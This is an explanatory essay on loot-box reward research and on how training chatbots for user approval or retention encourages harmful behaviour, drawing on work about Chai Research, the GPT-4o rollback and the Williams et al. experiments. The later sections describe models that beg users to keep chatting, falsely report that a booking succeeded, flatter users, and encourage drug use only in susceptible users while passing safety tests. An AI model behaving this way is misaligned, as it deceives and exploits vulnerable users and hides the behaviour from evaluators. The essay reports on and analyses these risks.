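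Past failures do not improve the odds. A player who has opened 20 boxes without success will still need another ten on average, even if a win feels due. Slot machines work the same way, with a constant chance of winning on every play and no upper limit on a losing run.

Now suppose that the game guarantees the card in the 20th box. The average falls to

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{20}}{0.1} \approx 8.8$$

and nobody pays more than £40. The guarantee helps the unluckiest players most, but it also gives them a reason to keep buying. At the start, a player can expect to need 8.8 boxes. After 15 failures, the expected number still to buy is only 4.1. Without the guarantee, chasing the card after a losing run is no better a bet than starting afresh, but with it each failure makes the next purchase more attractive.

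### Why unpredictable rewards might be addictive

Zack, St. George and Clark (2020), in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*, argue that gambling can cause addiction because its rewards are uncertain. Their explanation centres on dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn about rewards and pursue them. Dopamine cells respond to reward prediction errors, which are differences between the reward received and the reward expected. If a signal always precedes a sip of juice, the cells come to respond to the signal and stop responding to the juice.

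The neuroscientist David Redish theorizes that addictive drugs bypass this process. They activate dopamine directly, so every dose registers as better than expected and the drug keeps becoming more attractive. Zack and colleagues propose that gambling can have a similar effect without a drug, because a gambler can never fully predict a win.

The analogy is incomplete. Suppose that the player values the card at 1 and knows the odds, and so expects 0.1 from each box. A win produces an error of +0.9 and a miss produces an error of −0.1. Misses are nine times as common, so the errors average out to zero:

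$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = 0$$

In Redish's theory, a drug produces a positive error every time. For gambling to have the same runaway effect, something must stop the disappointments from cancelling out the wins. Zack and colleagues suggest that missing an expected reward is a form of stress that can make the dopamine system more sensitive. They also point to evidence that dopamine rises while the outcome is unknown.

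That evidence comes from an experiment by Fiorillo and colleagues, who showed monkeys pictures that signalled a chance of juice between 0 and 100 per cent. When the outcome was uncertain, the monkeys' dopamine cells fired faster and faster until the juice was due. The increase was greatest at 50 per cent, where the outcome is also most variable. If a reward is worth 1 and arrives with probability $p$, its variance is

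$$p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 at 50 per cent, 0.09 at 10 per cent and about 0.01 at 1 per cent.

A loot box with a 1 per cent chance of a prize can still be exciting. The formula compares prizes of equal value, but games tend to make rare prizes more valuable. If the average payout stays at 1, a prize with probability $p$ must be worth $1/p$, and the variance becomes $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at 50 per cent, 9 at 10 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. Fiorillo and colleagues also found more dopamine activity when the size of the reward varied most.

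It is less clear that this activity drives behaviour. Later experiments suggest that the rise may depend on the reward getting closer in time, not on uncertainty alone. The monkeys also licked the juice spout more as juice became more likely, so their licking tracked the probability of a reward rather than the uncertainty. An experiment with rats supports the theory better. Researchers made a lever an unreliable signal of food and varied the amount of food and the lever's location. The rats went from looking at the lever to sniffing and biting it, which rats trained with predictable rewards did not do.

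### Layers, resolution and frequency

A game can vary its rewards in several ways at once. A player pack in a football game may or may not contain a star, the star may be good or extraordinary, and there are many possible stars. The timing of a reward can vary too. The University of British Columbia's Centre for Gambling Research, which Clark directs, gives loot box prizes as an example of a reward with many variants. If each variant is a new surprise, players may take longer to get used to the rewards.

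The centre also stresses resolution, meaning that the person finds out what they got. Uncertainty that never resolves is much less appealing. A loot box resolves within seconds, often after an animation that builds suspense.

Game companies often compare loot boxes to packets of trading cards, which also have random contents. Clark told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that the important difference is how easily someone can chase a prize by immediately buying again. A child who opens a disappointing packet in the playground has to go back to the shop, while a player can open another box at once. This argument is reasonable, but the slot machine experiment gives some reason to doubt that faster is always worse, because the longer wait was associated with more persistence. However, a ten-second wait may work very differently from a wait until the next day.

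### Wanting and liking

Zack and colleagues draw on incentive sensitisation theory, which distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it. Wanting is the pull towards a reward and the things that signal it, such as an unopened box, while liking is the pleasure of getting it. In an addiction, wanting can grow without a matching growth in liking, which could explain why someone keeps doing something they no longer enjoy. The young player who described their brain saying "keep opening" when everything else said stop seems to be describing something like this.

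*Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses* reports two experiments in which loot box users watched videos of boxes opening in the game Overwatch. Rarer items gave them more pleasure and a stronger urge to open another box, so liking and wanting rose together, as they would for almost any good prize. The experiments show that players care about rare items, but to separate wanting from liking, researchers would need to find players whose urge to open boxes grows while their enjoyment stays flat or falls.

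### Whether gambling is a good model

James and Tunney (2017), in *The need for a behavioural analysis of behavioural addictions*, argue that findings about gambling may not apply to other behavioural addictions, because the reinforcement schedules may not be comparable. Gambling has an unusual schedule, and slot machines add near misses and payouts smaller than the bet, which are losses but come with the sounds of a win. Drugs reward the user more or less every time, so unpredictable rewards can't be necessary for addiction, and an activity without them could still be addictive.

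James and Tunney also complain that researchers often mention conditioning without identifying the reward or the action it reinforces. They think the gambling model probably does apply to internet gaming. Their objection hardly applies to paid loot boxes, whose odds work much like a slot machine's. It applies more to activities whose rewards vary only in quality, so any comparison with chatbot replies needs its own argument.

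Zack and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that much of daily life is uncertain but most of it is not addictive. They answer that a person's needs also matter. Food has a stronger pull on a hungry animal, and a large payout has a stronger pull on a gambler in debt. Including needs makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because it could explain equally well why a feature hooks one player and bores another.

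### Gambling, gambling problems and gaming disorder

Studies of loot boxes measure different outcomes, and summaries often merge them. A 16-year-old who buys a single scratch card has started gambling but has not been harmed. A gambling problem involves harm or loss of control over gambling, and is separate from gaming disorder. Evidence of one outcome may be only weak evidence of the others.

Zendle and colleagues found a stronger link between loot box spending and gambling problems at ages 16 to 18 than in adults, accounting for more than twice as much variation. They recruited through about 100 Reddit forums for games with loot boxes, and 88 per cent of the participants were male. People with strong feelings about loot boxes may have been more likely to answer, which could have distorted the result. However, in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2019)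 surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know what the study was about and found a link almost the same size as in their earlier survey of volunteers. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link.

*Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder* (González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues, 2023) measured all three outcomes in 2,213 Spanish adolescents aged 11 to 17, who were surveyed in December 2020 and again in May 2021. A quarter had bought loot boxes in the year before the first survey, close to the 27 and 29 per cent in other surveys cited in *Heavy spenders in digital games*. The table gives relative risks (the rate among buyers divided by the rate among non-buyers) with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

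| Outcome at the second survey | All | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any online gambling | 2.28 (1.80–2.89) | 1.96 (1.43–2.70) | 3.59 (2.31–5.56) |
| High score for gambling disorder | 4.00 (1.53–10.41) | 2.32 (0.68–7.83) | 10.74 (2.35–48.96) |
| High score for gaming disorder | 1.46 (0.73–2.88) | 0.60 (0.24–1.50) | 8.91 (3.20–24.88) |

The result for online gambling is the most precise, and implies that roughly 19 in 100 buyers gambled online, compared with 8 in 100 non-buyers. The estimates for disorders are much less certain, because only 25 adolescents reached the questionnaire's cutoff for gambling disorder and 35 reached the one for gaming disorder. The large ratios for girls rest on at most 9 girls who reached the gambling cutoff and 15 who reached the gaming cutoff, so a few different answers could have changed them greatly. Across the whole sample, buying loot boxes did not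 significantly predict gaming disorder.

Even the gambling result is weaker than it looks. González-Cabrera and colleagues did not exclude adolescents who already gambled, and buyers were 2.87 times as likely as non-buyers to gamble online at the first survey. The later ratio was smaller, at 2.28, but the gap should have grown if buying loot boxes had led many new people into gambling over those six months. The main analyses split the results by sex but did not adjust for impulsiveness or family circumstances.

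Adolescents who bought loot boxes before the first survey but then stopped scored 4.6 on a 36-point scale of gaming symptoms, close to the 4.0 of those who bought in neither period. Those who bought only in the second period scored 6.5, about the same as those who bought in both. Past buying therefore seems to have little association with symptoms once it stops. Loot boxes might cause symptoms only while someone is buying them, or adolescents might buy more when they become more absorbed in games.

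*Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements* (2025) describes how Grosemans, De Cock and colleagues at KU Leuven and Ghent University surveyed Belgian gamers aged 10 to 17 twice, a year apart. More than 2,000 answered each time, but the findings come from only the 561 who took part in both surveys. Those who had more contact with gambling-like elements at first showed a greater increase in gambling a year later. Early gambling did not predict later contact with these elements. The researchers described the effects as modest.

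This study is better than the Spanish one at establishing the order of events, because its cross-lagged model adjusts for earlier gambling. But it is weaker evidence about loot boxes, because the gambling-like elements also included prize wheels, social casino games and gambling videos. The gambling outcome was also broad, with scratch cards the most popular form. In *Study suggests gambling in video games leads to increased gambling among teenagers*, De Cock told Belga News Agency that only a small percentage of young people gamble problematically. The study is therefore evidence about starting to gamble or gambling more, and does not show that many of these teenagers developed a problem.

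A review of this research, *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, found five longitudinal studies of adolescents, all of which reported that early exposure predicted later gambling problems. The type of exposure varied across the studies and included loot boxes and gambling advertisements. Of four studies of adults that tested for such an effect, two found it.

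### A test in young adults

*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (2025) reports a study in British Columbia led by Lucas Palmer under Clark's supervision. Unlike the Spanish study, it excluded people who already gambled, but its participants were young adults aged 19 to 25. Palmer's team asked them how much they had spent on loot boxes and how much on direct purchases, where the buyer knows what they will get. This comparison helps separate random rewards from a general willingness to spend money in games.

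The study was small. Of 83 people who did not gamble at first, 54 returned after six months, and seven of those had started gambling. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31 per cent higher odds of starting, but the result was not statistically significant. The team then ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with prior expectations, in this case drawn from an earlier study by Brooks and Clark. This analysis estimated that the odds rose 27 per cent per doubling, with moderate evidence for an effect. At that rate, spending $80 instead of $10 would roughly double the odds. Direct purchases had almost no effect.

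Loot box spending also predicted how much people later spent on gambling, even in the non-Bayesian analysis. But the Bayesian result about who starts gambling does not independently confirm the earlier study, because most of its evidence came from that study. The question "Do you currently gamble?" was also imprecise, because someone who answered no might have gambled before. Palmer and colleagues did not measure gambling problems at follow-up, so their results concern only gambling and spending.

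### Whether buyers were already drawn to gambling

Some adolescents may both buy loot boxes and gamble because they enjoy taking chances with money. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adolescents are thrill-seekers. Sixty per cent of the thrill-seekers and 20 per cent of the others buy loot boxes. A year later, 30 per cent of the thrill-seekers and 5 per cent of the others gamble, whether or not they bought loot boxes.

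| | Thrill-seekers | Others | Later gamblers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought loot boxes | 120 | 160 | 36 + 8 = 44 | 15.7% |
| Did not buy | 80 | 640 | 24 + 32 = 56 | 7.8% |

Loot box buyers are twice as likely to gamble later, which is close to the ratio in the Spanish study, although loot boxes have no effect on anyone.

Thrill-seeking could explain both behaviors even when loot box purchases come first. Loot boxes are available to 11-year-olds, while most forms of gambling are illegal until adulthood, so a thrill-seeker would usually encounter loot boxes first. Buying them could therefore predict later gambling without causing it. This also limits what the Belgian study can show, even though it found no effect in the reverse direction.

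Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which loot box buyers have more gambling problems only because more of them gamble. Hing and colleagues (2022) found a link between loot boxes and gambling problems in adolescents after adjusting for participation in monetary gambling. *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (Petrova, 2026) reports a link among adults who all gambled already. Differences in impulsiveness or in how strongly people react to winning could still explain both findings. The University of Plymouth describes surveys that linked risky loot box use to impulsiveness and past gambling problems, as this explanation would predict.

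Loot boxes may well attract people who are prone to gambling and also make some of them gamble more. Longitudinal studies modestly support the second effect, with stronger evidence that loot boxes lead people to start gambling than that they lead to gambling problems. Evidence that loot boxes cause gaming disorder is much weaker.

### Randomness or spending money

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) compared spending on loot boxes with spending on other game items in a survey of 7,422 gamers. Loot box spending accounted for 5.4 per cent of the variation in problem gambling, while other spending accounted for only 0.4 per cent. If the link with loot boxes reflected poor control over spending in general, the two figures should have been closer. The difference suggests that the random contents of loot boxes matter, though this might be because they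 attract people who already have gambling problems.

Zendle (2019), in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, compared the spending of 112 Heroes of the Storm players before and after the game removed its loot boxes. In general, problem gamblers' spending fell significantly compared with that of other players. This is some of the best evidence that loot boxes draw extra money from people with gambling problems, and it is hard to explain by a general lack of control over spending. But the study was small, its results were complex, and it had no comparison group that kept the loot boxes. It also did not measure whether anyone's gambling problem began or improved.

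Randomness may matter mainly when money is at stake. In *Paying for loot boxes is linked to problem gambling*, Zendle, Cairns and Barnett (2020) compared different kinds of loot box in a survey of 1,200 people. Near misses, prizes that players could sell and the use of in-game currency may each have slightly strengthened the link with problem gambling. But they mainly concluded that buying loot boxes with real money was linked to problem gambling whatever other features the boxes had. The findings are therefore hard to extend to rewards that cost the user nothing.

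An experiment can better separate the effects of randomness from those of spending. In *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* (2022), D'Amico, Drummond and colleagues had 153 adults play a matching game for 20 minutes. One group could use coins earned in the game to buy loot boxes containing one of three power-ups at random, another could choose the same power-ups directly at the same price, and a control group had no power-ups. Afterwards, participants took a common test of risk-taking in which they inflated virtual balloons that earned more with each pump but paid nothing if they burst.

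All three groups took similar risks. The data were 8.8 times as likely if loot boxes did not increase risk-taking relative to no rewards as if they did. For loot boxes relative to fixed rewards, the figure was 10.6. Players in both reward groups bought an average of 12 rewards. The similar risk-taking contrasts with animal research cited in *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, in which animals made riskier decisions after unpredictable rewards than after rewards on a fixed-ratio schedule.

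The equal number of purchases is harder to interpret because players who chose their power-ups could always pick the most useful one, which made the loot boxes worse value. Randomness may have made up for that, or the players may have had nothing else to spend their coins on. Either way, the experiment found no sign that random rewards made people buy more.

D'Amico and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their findings. Twenty minutes is too short for a habit to form, no power-up was extremely rare, and the coins were easy to earn. They used virtual currency to protect participants who might have gambling problems, and only two participants were in the highest-risk group. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against a quick, general effect of random rewards on risk-taking, but it could easily have missed a slow effect on a few vulnerable players who spend real money. The idea that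 unpredictability itself causes loss of control remains plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in people over the months such a problem would take to develop.

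## Training chatbots on user approval and retention

Game designers set the odds of a loot box directly, while a chatbot's habits come largely from training. Its developers may therefore not know in advance which habits user signals will encourage. Premise 3 of the argument from games to chatbots depends partly on what those signals reward.

### Four ways a user signal can shape a chatbot

| Use of the signal | What happens | Example |
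|---|---|---|
| Training reward | An update makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely | Thumbs-up ratings in reinforcement learning |
| Filter | The chatbot stays the same, but a reward model picks one of several candidate replies | Sending the reply most likely to get an answer |
| Release test | The company compares two versions and ships the one with better results | Choosing the version whose users return more often |
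| Product target | Managers judge the product by a number, and staff look for changes that raise it | A goal of 5 per cent more daily users |

A training reward or a filter can draw on millions of labelled replies, so it can pick up small details of wording. A release test yields only one decision for each pair of versions. A product target affects the model only indirectly, by influencing which changes staff propose and which test results they care about. A company can use all four at once, basing some on approval and others on retention.

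### How Chai Research selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how the company turned its users' behaviour into a filter. They reasoned that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so the best sign of quality is that people keep talking and come back. Three of their measures matter most here:

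- Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation.
- Retry rate is the share of replies that users ask the app to write again.
- Day-30 retention is the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

In a blog post about the system, Chai Research called retention its "north star metric". But a retention test takes a month, and each group of users has to keep the same chatbot throughout. The company therefore used conversation length as a proxy, which it could usually measure in 12 hours.

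Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2 per cent had more than 500. Such extremes make an average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This was statistically sensible, but it excluded the roughly 6,400 conversations with more than 500 messages, where compulsive use would have been easiest to find.

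The chatbot itself was GPT-J, an openly available language model, which the team fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. They then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Instead of paying people to label them, they took labels from what users did next. In a conversation with $T$ chatbot replies, reply number $i$ gets the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le T-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > T-K \end{cases}$$

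where $K$ is the number of further messages the user must send for the reply to count as engaging. If $K$ is 1, every reply that the user answers counts as a success and only the last one counts as a failure. If $K$ is 2, the last two replies of a ten-reply conversation are failures. The team found that 2 worked better than 1, and that higher values brought no further gain.

The label does not reflect why a conversation ended. It marks the chatbot's last reply as a failure whether the user got bored, had a bus to catch or went to bed on time.

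Behavioural labels are also much more common than stated approval. Chai Research reported that each day its users retried replies about 14 million times, ended 6 million conversations and made 2.1 million edits to replies, but gave only 700,000 star ratings. With more than 30 behavioural signals for every rating, a company has a practical reason to learn from behaviour even if it would rather know what users think.

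The team trained a reward model, a small version of the language model GPT-2, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. The app then used best-of-$N$ selection, in which GPT-J generated $N$ candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Raising $N$ from 4 to 16 increased conversation length by about another 14 per cent, but more candidates require more computing and can slow the reply. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

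### A user who needs to sleep

Suppose that a user types "I need to sleep", and the chatbot writes four candidate replies. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate reply | Predicted chance of another message |
|---|---|
| "Good night. Sleep well." | 10% |
| "Good night! Good luck with the test tomorrow." | 25% |
| "Okay, but I never told you who was at the door." | 50% |
| "Please don't go yet. I hate being alone." | 65% |

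When a user says goodbye, the reward model that filters the chatbot's replies selects a plea to stay, although nobody programmed the chatbot to discourage goodbyes. The chatbot can write such a plea because novels contain plenty of them. The reward model scores it highly because users often answered similar lines in the past, if only to apologise. A plain "good night" scores badly because few people reply to one.

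Selection can also make a rare behaviour common. If the chatbot writes a plea in 5 per cent of its candidates and the filter always prefers it, the chance that the user sees one is

$$1 - 0.95^N$$

which is 19 per cent with four candidates and 56 per cent with sixteen.

This is a prediction based on the method, because Irvine and colleagues did not publish an analysis of what the winning replies had in common. It is plausible, and researchers have recorded companion apps producing similar pleas when users say goodbye.

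### What Chai's tests found

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the filter. With the best settings, the filter lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent. In a separate 30-day test, they compared reward models that predicted different things, using a separate group of new users for each. The table shows the changes relative to no filter.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
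|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 per cent increase would bring that to 13.

The filter that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between 12.1 and 24.7 is only about twice the combined margin, but that is large enough to take seriously. A retry suggests that the user disliked the reply, and avoiding disliked replies seems to have brought people back more effectively than prolonging conversations. Perhaps a chatbot's plea to stay gets one more message but makes the app slightly more tiresome to return to.

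Avoiding bad replies again increased engagement more than seeking the best-liked ones. Users gave the maximum four stars in 84 per cent of ratings. A filter that aimed for four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, which was indistinguishable from zero, while one that aimed for at least three stars lengthened them by almost 10 per cent.

The experiments are strong evidence that a simple filter can change how much people use a chatbot, since they were randomised and involved thousands of real users. They did not measure sleep, mood or loss of control.

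GPT-J is now very old, but Chai Research still works in a similar way. As of May 2026, the company's *Applied Research* page listed filtering candidate replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and routing messages between several models among its techniques. The page named engagement and monetisation as measures that rise when the AI improves. It did not specify which user signals train the current reward models, so the 2023 labels may no longer be in use.

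### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used user approval both as a training reward and as part of the release test for its GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew. The update combined a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including some to memory and data freshness. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

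An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, but loses by 0.65 to 0.75 if the two signals are weighted equally. The flattering reply wins whenever the primary signal has less than two-thirds of the weight.

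Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. A/B tests of ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use were also favourable. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user data and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

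The episode does not show how much effect thumbs-up ratings had on their own, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It is better evidence about the release test, because OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the only warning it had.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that it now planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people soon tire of, but someone can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side.

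The New York Times reported that retention played a larger part. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it. The newspaper also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, aiming to raise daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

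OpenAI's account and the reporting are compatible, since OpenAI's tests measured patterns of use, among other things. But OpenAI stressed ratings and its failure to test for sycophancy, while the newspaper described a company that wanted users to come back. If the reporting is right, retention influenced which version OpenAI chose and the target behind that choice, even though the new training reward came from user approval.

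### Why people like sycophantic replies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 US adults each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

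People who talked to the approving version rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 per cent higher. They also trusted it more, but they came away 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed, and that they see a source as fairer when it treats them favourably. Many participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "honest", so they may not have recognised the flattery. In the experiments with written scenarios, a warm, human-like style did not change how far people thought they were in the right, which suggests that agreement mattered more than tone.

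However, the experiments compared the agreeable chatbot with one that condemned the user, so they can't separate the appeal of agreement from the unpleasantness of being told off. They also measured whether people intended to return rather than whether they returned. Participants were 38 on average, much older than the adolescents in the gaming studies.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, without labels and in random order. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Even with a neutral option, a small majority (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic version as the one they would most want to keep talking to. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people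 who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups chatted every other day. Participants with a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than those with a neutral one, and the feeling grew faster, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with other people.

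The drop in satisfaction is small and came from an exploratory measure. The study also set the schedule of conversations, so it cannot show whether sycophancy makes people choose to return. It does show that sycophancy's appeal can outlast a first impression, which matters for OpenAI's hope that long-term satisfaction would be a safer signal.

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be good conversation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that replies that scored high for social sycophancy also showed more receptiveness, a way of engaging with other people's views that helps in disagreements. A chatbot can acknowledge why someone is angry and still tell them they were wrong, so a measure that treats the acknowledgement as a fault will overstate sycophancy.

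### From preferences to a sycophantic model

Even if people like flattery, training on their preferences makes a model more sycophantic only if the reward model learns to favour it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three large collections of human preferences and calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Ties were the most common result in all three.

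| Collection | Who judged the replies | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on an open site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Users' overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is harmless because users are often right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they clearly preferred responses that agreed with them. The situation was similar in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where people discussed conflicts in which they might be at fault.

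Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training enlarges such a preference. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In a simple case where every agreeing reply scores $d$ more than every correcting reply, the odds of agreement change as follows:

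$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta d}$$

If the untrained model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time (odds of 0.25) and the reward favours agreement by $d = 1$, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time after training at a strength of 1 and 65 per cent at a strength of 2. If the reward instead favours correction by the same amount, training at a strength of 1 reduces agreement to 8 per cent. Stronger training therefore moves the model further towards whichever response the reward favours.

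To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each factual question in a set where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ selection made the chosen replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Approval training can thus teach a model to correct people on most questions but agree with them on a large minority.

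Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they will prefer replies that repeat their own mistakes. The Chatbot Arena result for moral claims fits this idea. HH-RLHF's higher overall figure does not obviously fit, but the datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier training signal than ratings from independent judges.

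### Training on feedback that a model can game

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model much more strongly toward high user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. They repeatedly trained the model on those ratings, using new conversations for each round.

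In one task, the simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users in therapy-like conversations wanted to go back to drugs, violence or theft. They rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to provide it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

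Assuming that every user rewards such encouragement would be unrealistic, so the team also ran the therapy task with only 2 per cent of users doing so. Each user had a written background that hinted at gullibility or dependence in the susceptible 2 per cent and at independence in the others. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour among the susceptible users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The result held even when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

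Simple arithmetic explains why so small a group is enough. Suppose that encouragement earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while sensible advice earns 0 from both. A model that encourages everyone averages

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times (-1) = -0.96$$

but one that encourages only the susceptible users averages +0.02. The gain is tiny, yet it beats treating everyone sensibly, so training can find it if the conversation reveals who is who. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

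To prevent these behaviours, the team mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to stop the harmful encouragement, but the model scored better on standard safety tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users showed no change on standard tests for sycophancy.

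The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real product. All the users were simulated, and they may reward harmful replies more consistently than real people would. The models were small by current standards, although similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The targeting is the most worrying result for adolescents, because a product could look safe on average while treating its most vulnerable users worst.

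### Learning from live conversations

Developers no longer need ratings, because they can learn from what users say next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5 per cent of user messages, the person tried again and gave feedback on what they wanted, while only 1.25 per cent of messages contained praise.

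Their training method uses this feedback in two ways. When a user objects to a reply, the model rewrites it in light of the objection, and training favours the rewrite over the original. When there is no objection, the method summarises the user's past conversations as a written profile, and a reward model scores 64 candidate replies by how well they suit that user. Training then favours the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest. Both versions did better than the comparison methods at personalisation and following instructions.

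Neither version rewards long conversations, and an objection such as "I asked for this year's figures" is much more informative than a thumbs-down. But people also object to correct replies. If someone insists that a friend deserved an insult, a rewrite that satisfies them may be a worse answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related risk with user profiles: putting a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. They did not train on the profiles, so the result only suggests what such training might reinforce.

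Several 2026 papers take this further by training models on users' conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares what a model would write before and after seeing the user's next message, and trains it towards the second version. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on natural conversations instead of labelled pairs, and these match or beat some much larger conventional reward models. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) lets a personal assistant learn during use from repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback.

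Some of these methods closely resemble Chai's labels. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats a user carrying on without complaint as a mildly favourable signal. By that rule, a chatbot's plea for the user to stay would count as favourable if the user replied, "fine, five more minutes". The signal affects only which stored memories the system retrieves, so it has less influence than a training reward.

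*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) uses a simulated user's predicted probability of ending the conversation as a reward for the chatbot. The paper warns that chatbots trained this way may prolong conversations with meaningless questions or "forced conversation retention", so engineers already expect the failure in the sleep example.

### Where approval and retention diverge

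Training a chatbot on either user approval or retention encourages flattery. People rate sycophantic replies highly and say they would return to the chatbot that wrote them. The New York Times reported that users did return to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Replacing thumbs-up ratings with return rates would probably not solve the problem.

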